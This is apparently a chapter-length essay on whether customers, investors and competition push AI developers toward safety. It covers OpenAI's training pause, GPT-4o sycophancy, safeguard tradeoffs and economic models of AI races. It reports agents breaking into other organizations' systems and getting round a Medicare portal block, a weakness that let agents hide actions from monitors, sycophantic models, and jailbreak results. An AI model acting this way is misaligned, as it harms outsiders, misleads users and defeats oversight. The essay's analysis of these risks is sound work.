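### Whether fear of the market caused the restraint

In May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission, and training continued. In September, a model again got online without permission, and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. The company's own tests revealed the problem both times, so testing alone can't explain why it paused only in September.

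OpenAI now understood the danger better than in May, when nobody had connected the agent's messages to a wider problem, and its models were more capable. The public also knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so a second attack would have been far more embarrassing than the first. This public knowledge supports the market argument, because the exposure in July may have raised the loss OpenAI expected from another failure.

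If the September pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, it began around September 20, four days before the Australian announcement and five days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' conduct on US government websites. In that case, public anger about either can't have caused the pause, though OpenAI may have foreseen the anger. These dates conflict with Condon's report that the decision to pause came hours after the September 25 disclosure.

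Investors gave both companies a reason to be careful that autumn, when OpenAI was raising money and Anthropic was preparing its IPO. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called rogue agents a real investment risk that grows as agents gain more autonomy and access. But Anthropic had suspended its tests about two months before it filed, and in the filing it described pauses as a threat to revenue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. An IPO gives a company a strong reason to disclose what might hurt its shareholders, but it is much less certain that it makes the company more careful about harming strangers.

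Staff pressure would count as market discipline if the companies acted because they feared losing employees. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned after more than three years and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he said the company fixed problems only once they appeared, and that he thought this approach was nearly impossible to change from inside. He seems to have left after the September pause, so his resignation didn't cause it. An Anthropic researcher who quit in September with a warning about AI's dangers had worked there for less than two months, according to Newcomer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, by thezvi's reading of its filing. The public departures look too few to have forced either company to act, though complaints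 that stayed internal may have mattered more.

Officials were a more immediate threat. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack by early September. Reuters confirmed on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers, and Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Services Australia held several discussions with OpenAI on September 19, just before the pause. The Australian government then set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime, and it now plans an AI safety law in 2027. President Trump was more relaxed and ruled out "putting on brakes". The companies promised him only to police themselves.

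Fear of prosecution or a new law would explain why OpenAI cared about victims who had never paid it anything. It is a better explanation than fear of losing customers, because customers were buying more. It isn't clearly better than OpenAI's own explanation, which is that its staff saw a dangerous fault and wanted time to fix it. The shelved release is consistent with both explanations, and also with market pressure, because business customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions.

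It is hard to say how much safer outsiders are now. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organizations that study AI risk, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. Records of what OpenAI's managers discussed around September 20 would show whether they were thinking about customers, investors, prosecutors or the fault itself, and the official investigations may eventually make some of those records public.

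## Check which behavior customers reward

Few of OpenAI's customers had anything to lose when its agents broke into other organizations' systems. They have more to lose when a chatbot flatters them, because they may act on the praise, so they have their own reasons to reward candor. But they also enjoy flattery. Users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, pushed the company both toward candor and toward flattery over a span of four months.

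### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o more flattering. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new *reward signal*, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings had probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

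An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A user describes a weak business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The main training signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A small increase in the weight, from 40 to 45 percent, would therefore make training favor the flattering reply.

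OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. This is about as close as a developer can come to seeing the market's reaction before a release. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

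*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that once everyone had the update, users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

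Neither account mentions canceled subscriptions. The rollback therefore shows that complaints can bring a fast correction, but not that flattery lost OpenAI any business. The trial users may have liked what the public disliked because each of them saw only praise for her own ideas, while the public saw screenshots of praise for other people's bad ideas. Opinion was divided even then. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 percent of them, while other users valued the support and some treated it as a form of therapy.

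### The protests when GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff took questions on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression.

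The company relented almost at once. By August 8, according to Willison, it had said that $20-a-month Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o while it watched how many used it. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported the model's return on August 11. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that the model soon became a default option for all paying users and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. This time customers were canceling, and OpenAI restored the model only to people who paid. That looks more like market discipline than the April rollback does, though the cost of running an old model for hundreds of millions of free users may also explain the limit.

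The users who demanded GPT-4o back in August wanted a milder version than the one that drew complaints in April, because OpenAI had already removed the April update. They also may not have been the same people who complained in the spring. The two reactions are therefore not enough to conclude that customers punished flattery and then demanded it back. The August protesters' reasons varied. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment to the model in 402, or 27 percent. Other users had spent a long time adapting their work to GPT-4o's quirks and objected to losing a tool without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined roughly 57,000 posts and classed about 15 percent as accounts of experiences with GPT-4o and almost 10 percent as arguments about users' rights and AI governance.

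Still, many of the protesters missed the model's manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a developer may have the most difficulty withdrawing the product that does the most harm.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who could choose it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and developers can still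 use it through the API.

The protesters failed to save the model, but OpenAI said their feedback "directly shaped" its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more personality and with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A model can be warm without flattering users, but the two are hard to separate in training. An earlier paper in *Nature*, which shares three authors with a study of flattery described below, reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

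### What people choose in experiments

Protesters are a self-selected group, so experiments give a better idea of what other customers prefer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people each imagined being the writer of a Reddit post about a quarrel. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and each participant read an AI reply that either agreed with that judgment or took the writer's side. In the second, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

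In both experiments, people who got the flattering replies rated the replies' quality 9 percent higher. They trusted the model 6 to 9 percent more, depending on the measure, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a paper in *Science* under the same title, with results from three experiments involving 2,405 people.

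People described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. This fits the idea that customers can't judge flattery from their own use. Warning them may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering AI but not how much it swayed them.

The live experiment has a serious weakness as a test of what customers want, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who prefer flattery to condemnation might still prefer a fair assessment to either.

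In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

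In a separate trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations with one kind of chatbot, mostly about things they were doing or considering that might be unwise. People with the flattering chatbot consistently found it more helpful, and their sense that it understood them grew over time. OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction may therefore also favor flattery. People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they would be unlikely to blame the chatbot for this harm.

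More flattery doesn't necessarily sell better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, an "objective" version ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent and the most flattering version 8.7 percent. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, and the flattering versions did no better than the default.

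On these results, a developer gains nothing by adding flattery to a model that already flatters users a lot, but risks losing customers' approval by removing flattery. The objective version also had little visible benefit for users. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ between versions.

Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the objective version did it. If the problem is tone, a developer can train a candid but gracious model without losing customers, but if people dislike disagreement itself, the developer will lose customers however well the model phrases it.

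Customers may reward candor more in work where they can see whether they are making progress. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more flattering than the other, and rated them about equally helpful and reliable. They felt they had improved more with the less flattering one. But one participant rated that chatbot's reliability low because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

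These experiments measured ratings and choices by people who weren't spending their own money on a subscription. A 13 percent higher rating for likely reuse could mean far less than 13 percent more revenue. But even a small effect could matter to a large company. Suppose flattery keeps 1 percent of the hypothetical $50 billion company's customers from leaving. Flattery is then worth $500 million to the company, which counts toward *G*, the gain from a harmful choice. If exposure would cost the company 2 percent of its business, or $1 billion, the market deters flattery only when the chance of exposure is above 50 percent.

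### Safeguards that get in the customer's way

Customers dislike some safeguards because the safeguards block their harmless requests to protect other people. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of these requests but also 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

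The developer could loosen the filter so that it blocks 0.1 percent of harmless requests and 60 percent of dangerous ones. Customers would notice that false alarms fell tenfold, from 9,999 to about 1,000, but none would notice that the number of dangerous requests getting through rose from 5 to 40.

OpenAI does face pressure from users to refuse less. In the announcement that retired GPT-4o, it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which it listed among the areas users had said needed work. Some of those refusals protect nobody, so fixing them is good for everyone. A better filter can also block fewer harmless requests while letting fewer harmful ones through, so customer complaints may give companies a reason to fund safety research. But loosening the existing filter is quicker and would please customers just as much.

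Businesses faced a similar conflict with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic warned users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Stored conversations can help a developer find misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack split into innocent-looking steps. But storing them also leaves customers' confidential material on another company's computers.

It is not entirely clear why Anthropic kept the data. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes a post in which Kharazian wrote that regulators had set the storage requirements, and blamed these and the price for Fable's disappointing adoption. The quoted post doesn't name a regulator. The commercial incentive is the same whether customers avoided the product because it complied with outside control, as Kharazian's account implies, or because of a precaution Anthropic chose itself.

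Сизов links the complaints to a TechCrunch report of August 19 that OpenAI was trying to outdo Anthropic with new privacy protections for customers. This is much how defenders of competition say it should work, since customers objected and a rival offered them something better. But if storing data does help to catch attackers, competition to store less of it makes the attackers' potential victims less safe.

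Data retention may have mattered less than Fable's high price. Сизов also thinks Kharazian's explanation may be too simple, since Anthropic built Fable for a narrower range of uses than an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic could separate the effects of retention and price by comparing customers who paid the same price. If retention drove customers away, law firms and hospitals should have avoided Fable more than firms with less confidential data.

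### Cheaper models with weaker security

Buyers can also save money by accepting weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that pulled them away from the user's task. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results call for some caution because the US government is competing with China over AI, but the gaps are very large.

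The warning did not keep American firms away. In a June headline, Kharazian (2026) asked whether businesses were using Chinese AI again. In October, DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp Economics Lab's list of trending software vendors, along with services that give firms quick access to cheaper models. TypeSafe AI topped the list because its new model, Jev, had gained a percentage point of market adoption within a month. At that speed, many firms will buy a model before any outside tester has examined it.

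A trending list measures recent growth, so a vendor can appear on it while still small. As of June, few businesses used platforms that host open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and nearly all of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The government's results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. DeepSeek might have grown faster with better security. Researchers could check this by comparing its growth with that of an equally cheap and capable model that did well on the same tests.

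Buying DeepSeek can be sensible for the customer. A firm that uses it to sort product reviews, and gives it no access to private files or other software, faces little risk from a hijacked agent. The jailbreak results matter even less to that firm, because it doesn't plan to ask for help with a crime. The victims of people who do ask bear that risk, so by paying DeepSeek the firm helps fund a model with this weakness without being any less safe itself.

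### Where the customer's interest stops

Businesses pay for some kinds of safety. Their objections to data retention show that they care about confidentiality, and a firm that lets an agent into its systems has reason to want one that is hard to hijack. Resistance to hijacking protects the firm's files and also makes it harder for criminals to use the agent against other people.

Even when a safeguard protects both customers and strangers, the developer has a commercial reason to stop improving it before strangers are safe. Suppose one monitoring system catches 90 percent of an agent's harmful actions, costs $20 million, and brings in $60 million from customers who value it. A better system catches 99 percent, costs $100 million, and brings in $70 million. The company would make $40 million on the first and lose $30 million on the second, so it buys the first. That system misses ten times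 as many harmful actions as the better one, but customers have no reason to object if most of the remaining harm falls on strangers.

For some behavior, the customer's interest is opposed to the outsider's. When OpenAI's agent got around the block on the Medicare portal, it was looking for information it needed for its task. A customer who wanted that information might well prefer this agent to one that stopped and reported the block, though she would be furious if an agent deleted her own files. A developer that listened only to her would train its agents to respect her limits but find ways around everyone else's.

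It is unclear whether training can teach a model to respect its owner's limits without also teaching it to respect other people's. If it cannot, customers will buy safety for strangers without meaning to. GPT-6 Astra's test results are discouraging on this point, since it did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's coding tasks but worse in AISI's hacking simulations.

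## Weigh the pressure to release first

A developer that keeps improving a safeguard after its customers are satisfied spends money and gives a rival time to release first. In the deterrence condition, a close rival therefore raises both *G*, the gain from a harmful choice, and *s*, the share of business at risk.

The hypothetical $50 billion company could gain $200 million by releasing a model early, so it was deterred only if the chance of a $1 billion loss was above 20 percent. Suppose a rival with an equally good model would permanently take 1 percent of the company's business, or $500 million, if the company waited. The gain from releasing early rises to $700 million. Even if the rival's presence also doubles the loss from exposure to $2 billion, the company is deterred only if the chance of exposure is above 35 percent. Competition has therefore weakened the deterrent, and the loss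 from exposure would have to reach $3.5 billion to make it as strong as before.

With other numbers, competition would strengthen the deterrent. Several economists published models in 2026 that help to show which result to expect.

### When a single firm releases too soon

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a firm that has no rivals and a new AI product that may be unsafe. The firm can release the product in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and release it in the second. A safe product earns the firm a profit and gives consumers a benefit beyond what they pay. An unsafe one causes a disaster on release, and the firm then withdraws it. The firm pays for part of the harm and other people bear the rest. Testing can miss an unsafe product but never wrongly identifies a safe one as unsafe.

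The firm's best timing is also society's best timing when

harm the firm doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = consumers' benefit / firm's profit.

The firm ignores both the harm and the benefit to other people. If it ignores the same proportion of each, the two errors cancel out.

Suppose a disaster does harm of 100 and the firm pays 20, leaving everyone else with 80, four times the firm's share. If a safe product brings the firm 10 in each period and consumers 40, consumers also gain four times as much as the firm, and the firm and society want the same thing. If consumers gain only 10, the same as the firm, the firm is too quick to release.

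Suppose that the product has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, that testing catches 80 percent of unsafe products, and that the firm weighs both periods equally. If the firm releases now, it has a 70 percent chance of earning 10 in each period and a 30 percent chance of paying 20, which is worth 14 − 6 = 8 on average. If it tests first, it has a 70 percent chance of earning 10 once and a 6 percent chance of paying 20 for an unsafe product that the test missed, which is worth 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 on average, so the firm releases now.

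| Average gain to | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 8 | 5.8 |
| Society, if consumers gain 40 | 40 | 29 |
| Society, if consumers gain 10 | −2 | 8 |

When consumers gain 40, society also prefers an immediate release. When they gain 10, society loses from an immediate release, but the firm still chooses it because its own figures haven't changed. The firm would test first if it had to pay 50 of the harm instead of 20, which would make the two ratios equal again.

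Choi and colleagues treat the firm's payment as legal liability. Losing customers would affect the firm's decision in the same way, so market discipline could in principle supply the missing 30. The studies of polluters and British financial firms suggest that it would supply little of that when the victims are strangers. The condition can also fail in the other direction. If consumers gained 90, the firm would tend to wait too long, as people fear when they object that liability keeps useful products off the market.

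### When two firms rush and when they wait

Choi and colleagues then add an identical second firm and two features of the AI market. One is a first-mover advantage. A firm that releases a safe product alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives, perhaps because it has learned from its users' data, used its model to build the next one faster, or gained customers who find switching a nuisance. The other is correlated risk. Developers use similar methods, so if one firm's product is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too.

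The table applies their formulas to three sets of invented numbers. In all of them, a firm with no competitor would earn 10 per period from a safe product, and a firm with the whole market pays 20 if its product is unsafe. In the first two rows, each product has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, and the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market. In the last row, the chance is 45 percent, testing misses a quarter of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps only 60 percent.

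| | Each firm's gain if both wait | Each firm's gain if both release early | Gain from releasing early alone | Gain from waiting while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical risks, large advantage | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Both release early |
| Unrelated risks, large advantage | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | Both wait or both release early |
| Identical risks, small advantage, weaker test | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | Both wait |

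In the first row, an early release loses money on average in its first period, because it has a 60 percent chance of earning 10 and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. A perfect test would reveal the danger at no cost, so the firms would do best if both waited and earned 3 each. But if one waits, the other can earn 3.4 by releasing first. If one releases first, the other earns 2 by also releasing early and only 0.6 by following later. Both therefore release early and earn 2 instead of 3, which is what Choi and colleagues mean by a race to the bottom.

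When the risks are unrelated, both products turn out safe only 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the risks are identical. Each firm is therefore less likely to face a competitor in the second period, which makes a head start less valuable. Each then does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so both may wait or both may rush. Similar technology therefore makes a race more likely.

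In the third row, each firm would like the other to test the market first. Since the risks are identical, a rival's release shows a firm whether its own product is safe, and the firm loses little of the market by following. Neither goes first, although both would earn more if they released early together. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for the firms. When the possible harm is large and the two periods matter about equally, they find that the public does best if nobody releases early. In that case, the firms' reluctance to go first can protect people as well as a rule against early release would.

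How well each row fits AI depends largely on how much releasing first is worth. The switching data suggest it is worth less than developers' haste implies, since the leader on OpenRouter changed every few months and SpaceXAI gained business customers quickly. If latecomers can win customers this easily, a company that spends another month on testing can win them too. Easy switching would then reduce the pressure to rush.

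But developers may be seeking an advantage other than sales. A company whose model speeds up its own research could extend its lead with each new version, and customer data would not show this until the lead was large. Developers also act on the advantage they expect, which may be bigger than the real one. Price competition may add to the pressure. When Choi and colleagues let competition cut profits slightly, a race to the bottom became unavoidable under a wider range of conditions in one of the main cases they studied.

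Their results also depend on the assumption that a release always reveals whether the product is safe. This is nearly true for a model that insults its users. But if a model occasionally breaks into other people's computers, outsiders might not notice for months, as the Medicare case showed. If a fault can stay hidden, early release is more attractive because the firm often avoids the consequences, and a rival that waits learns less by watching. The assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product also fails for open-weight models, because other people already have copies.

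### What more rivals do to safety

Choi and colleagues leave out how much each firm spends on making its product safe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) focus on that choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of building AGI first.

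In this model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

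This result weakens the market argument, because it implies that a company can understand the danger, expect to suffer from it, and still not slow down. But the result depends on two strong assumptions, that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hit every firm. Neither holds for an ordinary chatbot update. A company deciding whether its model should flatter people less is competing for subscriptions, and a bad decision hurts it much more than its rivals.

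In the model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but how this affects the danger depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra money can make the race safer because each firm can afford both speed and safety. Restricting access to computing power, a common proposal for reducing AI risk, could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market. A handful of suppliers dominate the business market for AI, but the model provides no simple way to tell whether that is few enough for extra resources to make the race safer.

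Economists disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier analyzed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the main danger came from having at least two competitors, and adding more made them less reckless. Both models describe a race under a shared risk but have opposite results for the effect of adding racers, so we should be wary of any claim that breaking up or merging AI companies would make them safer.

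In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the speed and risk of a similar race. In the main scenario, three companies advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

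Companies in the model go faster than that because each counts only the damage to itself from the risk it adds, and because each wants the prize for arriving first. Gan estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the prize by removing these two reasons one at a time. The share depends on which is removed first, but the average is 65 percent, or 44 percent in a scenario that starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

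These numbers illustrate the argument rather than predict outcomes. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so that strength includes whatever the model's other forces can't explain. The companies' payoff leaves out their sales to customers during the race. This isolates the incentive to hurry, but it also means that customers can't punish companies in the model, so the model can't show whether such punishment would be enough to offset that incentive.

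### Whether one company's caution spreads

Slowing down would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals slowed down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can bring this about by convincingly committing to more safety and less speed, and that all the companies may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because rivals who expect the company to abandon it have no reason to respond.

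Gan is less hopeful. In that model, when one company adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than if the rule bound everyone. Depending on how the prize works, rivals might not slow down at all.

Part of the difficulty is knowing what rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose research carries a growing risk of a disaster that would wipe out both. While the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they do stop, because each knows that the other will see it stop and do the same.

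If rivals are slow to find out that a firm has stopped, the first firm to stop loses ground while the others carry on. Each firm would therefore rather wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster strikes, even though both would have preferred to stop. The same can happen if a firm strongly suspects, even wrongly, that its rival will never stop.

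Fudenberg and Koh recall that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that it would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again. Real pauses are easier to reverse, as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September showed, so a company risks less by trying one. But a pause that a company can end at any moment gives its rivals less reason to trust it.

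### Anthropic's conditional promise

On February 24, 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic revised its *safety framework*, the published rules on which safeguards each risk requires. It had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, quoted by Axios, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

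This is unusually direct evidence that caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because the company made its rule depend on its rivals' progress. The promise also lapses when the pressure to rush is greatest. Suppose three developers adopt the same clause and their models are about equally good. None has a significant lead, so none has promised to delay, even if all three would prefer to. A company well ahead of the others could keep its promise without losing much ground, but only until a rival caught up.

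The case for the change is serious. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the public may be no safer, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. Gan's finding that rivals only partly follow one company's restraint supports this argument. But the clause gives up whatever influence a firm commitment would have had. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, restraint spreads because rivals believe in it, and they have little reason to respond to a promise that ends as soon as they speed up.

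The revision doesn't show that Anthropic went on to release anything it would otherwise have held back. Later in the year, the company restricted Mythos even though customers wanted it, and suspended some of its riskier training. The clause also doesn't show how often commercial pressure determines the company's decisions. Choi and colleagues cite the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic two weeks before the revision. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but in the passage they quote, he doesn't name the source of the pressures.

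Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had only themselves to blame. In his view, they spent years stalling regulation, and the race might never have become so intense if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His claim is hard to verify, and the companies' records differ. But it fits the models in one respect, since a law would have bound each company's rivals too.

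### Safety practices that rivals copied

Amodei's "race to the top" would be the reverse of Anthropic's revision, and something like it has happened. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI released its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three frameworks link more dangerous abilities to stronger safeguards, though no law required the companies to adopt such rules.

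The companies were responding to the British government as well as to each other, because it had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying one when it requires a delay, and all three companies have since weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Rivals can evidently follow each other in loosening commitments as well as in making them.

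Researchers could test whether competition spreads safeguards by comparing those that slow a release with those that don't. If companies copy only documents, tests and monitoring tools, there is a race to the top, but a narrow one. The market argument would have much stronger evidence if some companies also matched each other's delays.

### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, after the summer's intrusions by AI agents, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

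Altman's promise, which came within days, is a clear case of one company following another toward more scrutiny. A company can take that step alone because admitting evaluators doesn't delay its next model and so does little to weaken its position. Slowing down could weaken it a great deal, and for that Amodei asked for an agreement. This is roughly how a company would behave if the models were right, but a sincere advocate of caution in a close race would behave the same way, so the essay is better evidence about the incentives than about anyone's motives.

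Research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues helps explain calls like this one. Companies may support common rules partly because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. According to UChicago Harris, this could explain why some leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about.

Besides finding faults, the evaluators might help companies stop racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep racing because each learns too slowly that the other has stopped. An evaluator inside each company could shorten that delay, but would need to see how fast the company is training new models and have its permission to tell outsiders. An evaluator who checks only the safeguards on a finished product could not reassure a rival about the company's speed.

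However, faster detection does not always help. When firms are unsure whether a rival would ever stop, it also makes waiting for proof before stopping more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop immediately, and only a larger improvement restores it.

### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi reproduces the text. Each company that trains and releases leading models should

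- monitor its models' abilities and conduct, including whether they break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outsider assess it; and
- make a committee of independent board members responsible for overseeing the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord includes no penalties. When a reporter asked President Trump whether it was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

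The companies would find it hard to admit they lack many of these measures. thezvi points out that OpenAI already had a suitable board committee before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the committee either didn't hear what it needed to or didn't act. thezvi still expects the companies to comply, because the measures are basic and obviously worthwhile.

In thezvi's view, the line about regular meetings matters most. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and companies had worried that even discussing common safety standards might be illegal. The accord doesn't change the law, but the government would be unlikely to sue companies for meeting after the president had asked them to. Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the accord, though they had opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. That is real progress toward common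 rules, but the White House brought it about, not customers.

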